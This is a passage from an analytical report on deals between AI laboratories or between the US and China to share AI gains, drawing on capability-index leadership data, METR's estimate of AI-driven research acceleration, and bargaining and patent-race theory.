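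In AI, the most important of those decisions may concern safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk grows as the gap widens. Under some conditions, each firm holds back because it expects its rival to do the same. This restraint is harder to sustain if a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But other models suggest that disclosing capabilities to rivals can make a race more dangerous.

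How much safety would justify losing the insurance? Suppose that disclosure before signing would remove a risk of catastrophe that leaves each side with 1 unit, but would also move the odds to 90 to 10. If shares then follow the odds, disclosure is worth its cost when it removes a risk of about 6 percent or more. If the two sides halve the surplus, a risk of 1 percent is enough. If disclosure moves the odds to 99 to 1 and shares follow them, the risk has to be about 19 percent. (These thresholds are calculations from Forethought's numbers, not findings of any of the papers.)

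News of a lead can also discourage cooperation on safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a state that leads, or that others think leads, may refuse to work with a rival for fear of helping it catch up. Governments might do better to let an official AI safety institute (AISI) examine systems for dangers without publishing a ranking. But *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) points out that companies may withhold information from such institutes unless the law requires them to share it. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. An institute that reported only to its own government would also give that government the private knowledge that causes adverse selection.

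### Signing first and publishing afterwards

The rivals can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing to share the gains before the news arrives. Hirshleifer found that once people have traded to the positions they want, they no longer worry about news that only reshuffles wealth, and they have a modest reason to support news that improves production. He thought this order was more realistic because people trade in markets all the time. AI rivals have no such market and hold no insurance contracts with each other, so they are unprotected when each new result arrives.

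Tabarrok (2024), in *Genetic Insurance*, describes a medical version of this remedy, which he first proposed in 1994. People pay a small fee before they take a genetic test. If the result is bad, the insurer pays them enough to cover their illness or their higher health premiums. If it is good, they lose the fee but can buy cheaper health insurance. Either way, they can plan their lives around the result. He notes in *Notes on Genetic Insurance* that the idea is somewhat Rawlsian, because everyone is behind a veil of ignorance about some of their genes.

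The economist John Cochrane later extended the scheme to any news that raises the cost of a person's insurance. AI rivals could make a similar contract covering only the next test rather than the whole race. If shares followed the odds and a test raised one side's chance of winning to 90 percent, that side would give the other 4,000 of its 9,000 units, and each would again have 5,000. They would need another contract before the following test.

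Genetic insurance works only if customers haven't secretly taken the test before buying it. An agreement to share the gains from AI has the same problem, because laboratories constantly test their own models. Suppose China is willing to sign an even split and doesn't suspect that the United States has already looked at its own test results, which will show either a 99 percent or a 1 percent chance of winning. Looking first raises the value of the American position from a guaranteed 5,000 units to about 6,750, because the United States can sign if it is behind and race if it is ahead. Both sides therefore have to sign before they can learn much from private tests about who will win, or else let each other see the results.

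After publication, the side that is ahead also has to keep its promise. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it will still want to stay in an even split, but with a 99 percent chance, it will stay only if leaving carries a penalty.

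## How uncertain AI leadership has been since 2023

The surplus from a sharing deal stays large until one side is nearly certain to win, so the rivals' need for insurance depends on how uncertain the outcome still is. Leadership can be more uncertain among laboratories than among states, since one American laboratory may overtake another every few weeks while the United States stays ahead of China.

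### Changes of leader among laboratories

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a running record of which AI model is best. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than fifty benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model. Globaia, which publishes charts of the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

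OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, topped the index for roughly a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no model since has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

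These 17 changes probably overstate the turnover among laboratories, because a laboratory's new model can overtake its own earlier one. On Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 follows OpenAI's own o1-mini, and o3-pro follows o3. Globaia counts only changes from one laboratory to another and finds 12 between March 2023 and November 2026. All 12 came after GPT-4's long period in first place, so since February 2024 a different laboratory has taken the lead about every 12 weeks.

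Many of these leads were also too small to be sure of. Epoch gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90 percent interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro broke o1's record in March 2025 with 144.6, but its interval starts at 142.6, so o1 may still have been the better model. Sixteen days later OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, and its interval overlaps with Gemini's. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Gemini's two-point lead over o1 equals less than two months of progress.

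The latest record was set by a larger margin in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, compared with 122 for GPT-4 in Globaia's series. If the frontier had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, it would have stood at about 167 or 168 in November 2026. A rival still on that trend would be five to six months behind. This lag is calculated from the published scores and is not Epoch's estimate. Epoch also refits the whole index as it adds models, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. Globaia leaves open whether the November result was a single jump or the start of a faster rise.

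### The gap between the United States and China

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China differ more widely. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent. But the article's only example of China catching up is DeepSeek-R1, which briefly matched the best American system in February 2025. One brief tie is weaker evidence of uncertain leadership than the repeated changes of leader among laboratories.

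Bloomberg Intelligence reached a similar figure in the autumn. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the firm found Chinese models trailing American ones by 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4.

The 3 percent gap understates how far DeepSeek's model trailed Anthropic's, because both scores were high. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100, about 14 percent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost. It ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 models on the list were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the figures, thought China's progress cast doubt on lasting American supremacy, but Bloomberg Intelligence did not conclude that China would overtake the United States.

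In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. He cited export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, nine months corresponds to about 10 points on the index, roughly five times Gemini's lead over o1. Ahmed's warning is compatible with Bloomberg's figures, since Chinese laboratories could have nearly caught up by September and still lose ground afterwards, particularly if they had relied on American models' outputs.

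The United States has the advantage in money and chips. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed private investment in China. According to Stanford's report, this comparison probably understates China's total because the Chinese state also funds AI. The United States produced 50 major models that year and China 30. Lea, however, credits Chinese researchers with getting more out of the hardware they can obtain, which would make American export controls less effective. He also expects China's AI industry to be unprofitable until perhaps 2030 because of a price war among more than 1,100 language models.

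This competition may make it harder to rule China out as a leader. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before its breakthrough wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025. A forecaster who had looked only at the best-known Chinese lab would have missed it. A deal between governments doesn't depend on which Chinese lab succeeds, provided that Beijing can commit its share of the gains.

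Even the nationality of a leading model can be unclear. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom, because it classifies models by the organisation's country and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google DeepMind's parent company is American, so anyone using the table to count national leads would credit Britain with a model whose profits go mostly to an American firm. A treaty that promised a share of a country's gains would have to specify which laboratories count as that country's.

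### Why the gap between open and closed models is a different gap

Anyone can download an open model, while customers can use a closed model only through a service. DeepSeek and several other Chinese laboratories publish their best models, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed. People therefore often use how far open models trail closed ones to estimate how far China trails the United States.

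China's lag behind the frontier and the lag of open models can change separately. If a Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its best work, open models would fall further behind without China losing ground. If an American company published a model close to the frontier, the lag of open models would shrink while China's stayed the same. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. The best open models of any size are at least as good, so they are also at most a year behind. That limit does not measure how far behind a Chinese laboratory would be with a data centre and an unpublished model.

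The gap between open and closed models matters to an early sharing deal in another way. If anyone can download last year's best model, a lead of a few months may be less profitable, because customers have a cheap substitute. The gains from leading then have to come from something the downloadable model doesn't provide, such as using the newest model before others have anything like it.

### What public rankings leave out

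Rankings of released models leave out those that laboratories use only internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Other laboratories may have had similar models, so a public ranking could have placed a laboratory too high or too low, or been right only by chance.

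Selected partners can also use a model before its public release. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partners were already using it to find and fix bugs. The Epoch Brief reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch infers that AI appears to be finding flaws on a large scale. An attacker who had such a model first could do a great deal of damage with a lead of even a few weeks, but would still be far from capturing all the gains from AI.

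A rival with an equally good model may still have much less computing power to run it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, guesses that AI companies run their own systems with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. Benchmarks compare only the models, so two laboratories with equally good models would score the same even if one had enough compute to run ten times as many copies.

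Public rankings can hide a change of pace as well as a change of leader. Mowshowitz argues that when Anthropic's internal models are included, its progress no longer fits a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The released models alone could be explained that way.

### Whether a lead grows by itself

AI might turn a short lead into a permanent one by speeding up AI research. A laboratory with the best model could use it to develop a better one, and its rivals, working with weaker models, would fall further behind each time. If this happened, a laboratory that held the lead for just seven weeks could keep it permanently.

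The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributes most of the current speed-up, tentatively about 80 percent, to Anthropic's use of AI.

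Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its research pace. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a reply reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine.

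Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. This protected Anthropic's position in the race but left its rivals guessing at their own odds, which invites adverse selection if they try to strike a deal. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the remaining benchmark evidence, and that most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research. Employees' own impressions are a poor guide. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, six times the speed-up that METR found for the company as a whole.

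Even if Anthropic did double its pace, that would not show that its lead was growing. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Globaia gives two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025 and sped up partly by catching up, or other laboratories' earlier models may have been better tuned to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low. If Anthropic was catching up, its fast progress would be evidence of an open race. A lead compounds only if the leader's AI speeds up research more than its rivals' AI does, and METR studied just one laboratory.

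The difference matters a great deal over a year. If two laboratories start level and one gains 29 points a year while the other gains 15, the faster one will be 14 points ahead after 12 months, or nearly a full year of its rival's progress. Likewise, if China were nine months behind and only the United States doubled its pace, the gap would grow to 21 months within a year, measured by the time China would need to close it at its existing speed. If both doubled, China would still need nine months at the old speed, or four and a half at the new one. (These are illustrations, not forecasts by METR.)

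The index's history so far gives little sign that leads compound. OpenAI led for a year with GPT-4, but Anthropic still overtook it, and later leads were shorter. But most of that history predates October 2025, when Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

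Globaia describes how the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, fed the finding into its own model on 10 November 2026. Three months earlier, even its most bullish forecaster had put the chance of such a fast pace below 4 percent. All six authors now expect that at some point in 2027 an AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match its best people in research judgment. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

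These forecasts are about when AI will become decisive, not who will have it. The forecasters think China could probably steal the training recipe and follow within a few months. If China only copied, it would still be second, so theft would mainly keep the winner from taking everything, which would make insurance less valuable.

### How much uncertainty is left to insure

The record of changing leaders gives a rough way to estimate a laboratory's odds. Suppose three laboratories compete, the lead passes to another about every 12 weeks, and either rival is equally likely to take it. Suppose also that whoever leads when AI becomes decisive wins all 10,000 units. The table applies the surplus formula, extended to three parties, to the chances that follow. (The calculation is this report's own.)

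| Time until AI becomes decisive | Chance that today's leader wins | Chance for each rival | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72% | 14% | 9,236 |
| 3 months | 46% | 27% | 9,905 |
| 6 months | 36% | 32% | 9,934 |
| 12 months | 33% | 33% | 9,935 |

On these assumptions, today's ranking is almost no help in predicting who will lead in six months, and the laboratories could insure nearly the whole prize. The result does not depend much on how fast the lead changes. If the lead changed only once a year on average, about as long as GPT-4 stayed on top, today's leader would have a 48 percent chance of winning in a year's time, and the surplus would be about 9,890.

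It depends much more on the assumption that a leader is no better placed than its rivals to take the lead again. If compounding or a secret model gave one laboratory a 90 percent chance and its two rivals 5 percent each, the surplus would drop to about 6,000, which is still a lot to insure. But the favourite would demand at least 40 percent of the prize, up from less than 1 percent when all three had equal odds.

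China's laboratories complicate a deal among the three leading American laboratories. If outsiders had a combined 10 percent chance of winning and the three split the rest equally, each would value its position at about 16 units. Agreeing to share equally among themselves would raise that to around 1,480, because they would lose only if an outsider won. This would be a large gain, but the new value would still be less than half of what they could guarantee each other if there were no outsiders.

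For the two states, so few changes of lead have taken place that a similar count would mean little. Another approach is to start from China's lag in months and ask how far events might depart from it. The next table assumes that China will reach decisive AI three or nine months after the United States on average, and that the actual difference follows a bell curve around that average. The left-hand column gives the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of a surprise. (Nine months is Ahmed's upper figure, three stands in for the "few months" of the AI Futures Project, and the spreads are assumptions.)

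| Typical surprise | US chance, 3-month lag | Surplus | US chance, 9-month lag | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 84% | 7,676 | 99.9% | 123 |
| 6 months | 69% | 9,400 | 93% | 4,593 |
| 12 months | 60% | 9,712 | 77% | 8,752 |
| 24 months | 55% | 9,779 | 65% | 9,590 |

Only surprises that affect the two countries differently can change which one leads. A blockade of chip supplies or a discovery in one laboratory could reverse the order, but a technical obstacle that delayed both countries by a year would not. The swing on LiveBench from 15 percent to 3 percent within a year suggests that the gap between the countries can change quickly, and progress at Anthropic surprised even forecasters who follow it closely. A spread of six months to a year therefore seems reasonable, which gives the United States a 60 to 93 percent chance of leading.

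Across most of that range, the two governments have a lot of risk to insure against, though less than the laboratories do, and the terms could soon favour the United States even more. In Forethought's model, the United States accepts an even split only if its chance of leading is no higher than about 92 percent. At 93 percent, China would have to offer it at least 54 percent of the prize.

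## Overconfidence and waiting

An outsider might put the American chance of leading at 60 to 93 percent, but whether the two governments sign a deal depends on each government's own estimate. Each might think its own chance is 70 percent. Rivals are mutually optimistic when, as in this example, their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent. Forethought's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that both sides agree on the odds.

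### How much optimism a deal survives

Each side's certainty equivalent depends on its own estimate. If the United States puts its chance at *a* and China puts its own at *b*, a split that satisfies both exists only if

10^(4*a*) + 10^(4*b*) ≤ 10,000.

When the two agree on the odds, *a* and *b* add up to 1 and some split always works. When both are optimistic, there may be none. The table shows the surplus as the two sides would see it if they were equally optimistic. (It applies Forethought's payoffs to beliefs that the paper does not consider.)

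| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Surplus with logarithmic utility | Surplus with square-root utility | Surplus if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | about 4,900 | none |
| 60% | 9,498 | 2,704 | no deal possible |
| 70% | 8,738 | 116 | no deal possible |
| 80% | 6,830 | no deal possible | no deal possible |
| 90% | 2,038 | no deal possible | no deal possible |
| 95% | no deal possible | no deal possible | no deal possible |

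Each side would accept an even split unless it thought its own chance of leading was above about 92.5 percent with logarithmic utility, or 70 percent with square-root utility. These limits are the same as when the two sides agree on the odds. If both are risk-neutral, any mutual optimism prevents a deal. Three laboratories with logarithmic utility would accept equal thirds until each thought its own chance was above 88 percent.

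An uneven split is also possible when both sides are quite optimistic. If the United States were 99 percent sure of winning and China put its own chance at 73 percent, they could still reach a deal, but the United States would take at least 91 percent of the prize.

Political scientists usually study mutual optimism as a cause of war and assume that states are risk-neutral. In the standard model, as Slantchev and Tarar (2011) set it out in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, a peaceful settlement is possible because fighting is costly, so each state will accept its expected winnings minus its costs. No settlement can satisfy both states if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent plus their combined costs, with costs measured as a share of what they are fighting over. In an early sharing deal, risk aversion makes agreement possible in the same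 way that the cost of fighting does in this model.

Fear of a catastrophe can also make a deal possible despite overconfidence. Suppose both governments believe that racing carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that would leave each with 1 unit, and that a deal would remove that risk. With logarithmic utility, each would accept an even split even if it were certain of winning any race that ended safely, because it would value racing at only 3,981 units. A risk of 7.5 percent would be enough, though with square-root utility it would have to be about 30 percent. But a government that overrates its chance of winning may also overrate its ability to keep its AI systems under control.

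### Whether rational rivals can both expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two sides hold conflicting estimates of their bargaining power. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, objected that rational leaders should see through their own optimism. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and both players pay a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or loses anything.

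Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play, since it beats three of the six numbers Bob could have and loses to only two. But Bob reasons the same way and will play only with a 4 or higher, so the best Alice can hope for with a 4 is a tie. She should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, and then a 5 is no longer good enough. Even two players with sixes would only tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

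Fey and Ramsay prove a general version. Suppose two countries go to war only if both choose to. Each must then expect its chance of winning to be at least as large as its share in a settlement plus its cost of fighting. Averaged over all the situations in which they fight, their chances add up to 1 and so do their shares in a settlement. Adding the two conditions together gives

1 ≥ 1 + the two countries' costs,

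which is impossible. The result also covers some leaders who ignore bad news. By the same logic, a laboratory with excellent private test results should lose some confidence if its rival also refuses to share, because the refusal suggests that the rival's results are good too.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that either country can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. The assumption fits an early sharing deal badly, because China cannot obtain 5,000 units by accepting an even split unless the United States also agrees.

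In the model Slantchev and Tarar prefer, one state makes a single offer to a rival that may be strong or weak. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 80 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A strong rival will then accept no less than 70 percent of the prize, and a weak one no less than 30 percent. If the first state offers 70 percent, it gets peace but keeps only 30 percent. If it offers 30 percent, it keeps 70 percent when the rival is weak and has to fight when the rival is strong. By their formula, the low offer is the better gamble as long as the chance of a strong rival is no more than two thirds. A state that makes the low offer knows it may start a war, but it is still acting rationally. Slantchev and Tarar call the state optimistic when it is confident enough to make the low offer, and they conclude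 that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, answer that this definition makes the conclusion true automatically. They add that the chance of war in this model falls as the first state grows more confident, because it fights only when the rival is strong. In the example, the chance of war is 67 percent when the state is barely confident enough to make the low offer, and close to zero when it is almost certain that its rival is weak. If both sides have private information, war can occur even when both are almost completely pessimistic, since a slightly stronger state may make a tougher demand to show that it is stronger. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, had already argued that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can start one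 alone.

The two papers disagree about why bargaining breaks down, but both accept that it can break down between rational parties. Either AI rival can race without the other's consent, so an early sharing deal could fail in the same way even if neither side is overconfident.

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 proof also assumes a common prior, meaning that the two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. They acknowledge that this assumption plays "a critical role" and that war may be possible without it. The assumption is a strong one for AI, because two founders who have read the same research may still disagree about which approach will produce the most powerful systems. Neither then has reason to treat the other's confidence as a sign that the other knows something they don't, and both can keep expecting to win.

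### Bargainers who already know their side

People can become overconfident simply by knowing which side they are on. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by having pairs of participants negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew they had the same information. They also knew that a Texas judge had read the material and decided how much, if anything, to award. Before negotiating, each participant judged what a fair settlement would be.

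Some participants learned which side they would represent before they read the testimony, and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew their side before reading more often failed to settle. Private information cannot explain the difference, because everyone read the same pages. The experimenters concluded that people who know their side interpret the evidence in its favour, and so expect more than the other side will give.

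Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, participants who knew their role before reading settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. The direction of the result therefore has better support than its size.

Related studies suggest that the bias can be costly. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports two experiments in which negotiators who failed to settle faced a strike that cost both of them money. In the first, the more their ideas of fairness favoured themselves, the longer the strikes lasted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found the same kind of bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. It also reports that the bias comes from weighing information selectively,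 and that bargainers reach agreement more often if someone helps them correct the bias.

None of these negotiators was deciding the future of a country. The experiment also kept some participants ignorant in a way that governments never are, since American officials know they are American when they study the evidence about AI. Signing before anyone knows who will lead does not remove this bias.

The wording of a proposal might reduce this bias. If a draft promises 60 percent of the prize to the United States, each government knows which share it is defending. If the draft instead promises 60 percent to whichever country leads, neither government knows whether it will receive 60 percent or 40, so each has less reason to persuade itself that the leader deserves more. Participants who learned their side late were in a similar position.

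Ideas of fairness can block a deal that would benefit both sides. At even odds, either government would gain from any share above 1 percent. If each believes it deserves 60 percent and refuses on principle to take less, they will still race.

### Waiting to persuade a rival

Optimists who could agree on terms may still put off doing so. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), the economist Muhamet Yildiz considers two people dividing a dollar. If they don't agree today, the dollar will be worth 70 cents tomorrow (one of a range of values Yildiz allows) and nothing after that. Each is certain that they will make tomorrow's offer. Whoever makes it can take everything, because the other gains nothing by waiting longer. Each therefore demands 70 cents today, and they don't reach a deal.

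If they have four rounds to negotiate, they agree in the first. The dollar still loses 30 percent of its value between rounds, and each is still certain of making every remaining offer. They would deadlock in the third round, because each would expect to take everything in the fourth. Refusing an offer in the second round would therefore mean waiting two rounds, by which time the dollar would have shrunk to 49 percent of its second-round value. Whoever made the second-round offer would have to give the other 49 percent and could keep 51 percent. Each expects to make that offer, but 51 percent of the second-round dollar is worth only about 36 cents in the first round, so both can do better by splitting the full dollar immediately.

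Yildiz proves that two bargainers will agree immediately if both know that they will stay optimistic for long enough, because waiting for a stubborn opponent gains them little. But this result mainly concerns optimism about the terms of a later agreement. For an AI laboratory, winning the race is an outside option, meaning something it could get without any agreement. Yildiz extends the result to one example in which the parties are optimistic about their outside options, but warns that parties may wait to take such options.

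Optimism does cause delay when each side expects the other to learn. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004), two players bargain over many rounds, and chance decides who makes each offer. Both think that they will make more of the offers than the other expects, and both revise their estimates as they see what happens. After *t* rounds, their estimates exceed 100 percent by

Δ / (*t* + *n*),

where Δ depends on how much they disagreed at first and *n* measures how firmly they held their first beliefs. New evidence changes their minds quickly in the early rounds, so each waits for the other to come round. They settle when learning becomes too slow to justify the cost of another round, although they still disagree.

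For example, suppose each player starts out 80 percent sure of making any given offer, *n* is 10, and a dollar loses 1 percent of its value each round. Yildiz's formulas imply that they will settle after 13 rounds at the latest. At that point, their estimates will still add up to 126 percent. The estimates would take 584 rounds to converge enough that optimism could no longer cause delay. If a dollar loses only 0.1 percent of its value each round, the players could hold out for as many as 66 rounds.

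Overconfidence can also delay an early sharing deal. Suppose a public test next month will convince both governments that one of them has a 90 percent chance of winning, and they will then split the surplus equally. The side that does well in the test will get 6,989 units and the other will get 3,011. If each side is 90 percent sure it will do well, waiting is worth about 6,425 units to each, and no split of 10,000 units today can give both that much.

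Under Forethought's payoffs, each side would prefer waiting to an even split if it were at least 60 percent sure of doing well in the test. At that threshold, it would put its overall chance of winning at 58 percent, far below the 92.5 percent at which it would rather race than share equally. If shares followed the odds after the test, so that the weaker side got only 1,000 units, the threshold would rise to 73 percent. Mild optimism about the next piece of news is therefore more likely to delay a deal than strong optimism about the race is to prevent one.

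Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines*, finds that optimists often delay agreement until a fixed deadline. This delay disappears if the deadline is random and they can make offers very frequently. The moment when AI becomes decisive is more like a random deadline, which should encourage rivals to settle sooner. A summit with a fixed closing date might encourage them to wait. Simsek and Yildiz, in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, model parties whose bargaining power changes only when an important event occurs, such as an election. Each may be optimistic that the event will help it. Two governments could put off a deal until after an election or the release of a new AI model, each expecting to come out stronger.

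### Paying the favourite to sign early

When news is on the way, the favourite may prefer to wait for it. Forethought's solution is for the weaker side to compensate the favourite for signing now. If the two sides always divide the surplus the same way, the weaker side loses by waiting, because its share of the surplus shrinks faster than its prospects in the race improve. Forethought cites the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will find a way to avoid waste, and concludes that both sides should want to sign early whatever the odds.

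This solution works only if the two sides nearly agree on their chances of winning. In the earlier example, where next month's news was equally likely to move the American chance of winning from 80 percent to 70 or 90, the joint gain from signing at once was only about 150 units. If China thought there was a 59 percent chance that the news would favor it, the gain would vanish and no payment would satisfy both sides. China would then put its own chance of winning at about 22 percent instead of 20, so a disagreement of less than two percentage points would delay the deal.

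The margin would be wider if waiting were itself harmful, for example because the risk of catastrophe grew. The two sides could also bet on their disagreement by making the terms depend on the news, unlike a payment for signing early, which is the same whatever the news.

### Why a permanent deal rewards holding out

Rivals may hold out even when they agree on the odds and expect no new information. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation between states in two phases. States first bargain over terms, then repeatedly decide whether to keep to them. Fearon agrees with earlier theorists that states keep agreements more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, but adds that a long future also gives each state more reason to bargain hard and delay, because it will live with the terms for longer.

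To illustrate Fearon's argument with hypothetical numbers, suppose an agreement will divide 1,000 units a year until a fixed date. One side can accept half now, or refuse for a year, getting nothing, and then receive 60 percent. With three years left, holding out reduces its total from 1,500 units to 1,200. With 20 years left, holding out raises its total from 10,000 to 11,400. If both sides reason this way, each spends the year waiting for the other to give in.

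Fearon finds some support for the argument in negotiations over trade and arms control, and thinks it may explain early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation do. An agreement to share the gains from AI could last far longer than those treaties, so the incentive to hold out could be much stronger. Forethought discusses an initial deal limited to resources that will be useful within about 20 years. A shorter term would make the first round of bargaining less important, but the two sides might then race to be the stronger side when the deal expired.

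Holding out is also riskier in an AI race than in an ordinary negotiation, because the race may end before the other side gives in. Suppose each side is equally likely to win the race, and a government can either sign now for 5,000 units or hold out for 6,000, which it is sure its rival will eventually offer. With logarithmic utility, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of the race ending first is below about 4.5 percent. A government that expects AI to become decisive within months should therefore sign, while one that expects the race to last for decades could easily decide that another year of bargaining is worth the risk.

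## What sharing the prize does to the race

A deal to share the gains changes what the parties receive when the race ends. It also weakens each party's incentive to hurry, so they may spend less on research or take more care. Economists have studied this incentive since the 1970s in models of patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize.

### Patent races

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), the economist Glenn Loury modeled a research race in which the more a firm spends, the more likely it is to make the discovery in any given month. Firms in his model pay for all their research at the start, and each spends less when another rival enters. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reformulated the model in 1980 so that firms pay as they go until one of them wins. With that change, each firm spends more when another rival enters. AI laboratories keep paying for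 staff, electricity and chips as long as the race lasts, so Lee and Wilde's version fits them better.

Both models give the loser nothing, but it is easy to add a payment for losing. Suppose two rivals make the discovery at rates of *a* and *b* a year, the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*. With a yearly interest rate of *r*, the race is worth

(*aW* + *bL* − yearly cost of research) / (*r* + *a* + *b*)

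to the rival whose rate is *a*. That rival should speed up for as long as the extra cost is less than the gap between winning now and carrying on with the race. Sharing narrows this gap because it makes winning worth less and losing worth more.

The table works this out for a prize of 10,000 units, an interest rate of 5 percent and research that costs 5,000*a*² units a year. Both rivals are risk-neutral. (The numbers are illustrative and come from neither paper.)

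| Winner gets | Loser gets | Expected time to discovery | Value of the race to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 9 months | 3,178 |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 16 months | 3,821 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 30 months | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 53 months | 3,865 |

Each rival here gains up to 822 units from sharing because they waste less on speed. The rivals are risk-neutral, so none of this gain comes from insurance. A 60–40 split brings them to the pace they would choose if they were one firm. An even split makes them slower than that, because each pays the full cost of its own research and gets only half the benefit. This free-riding is a loss if the invention is harmless, but the slower pace may be worth having if speed also brings a risk of catastrophe.

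### Research joint ventures

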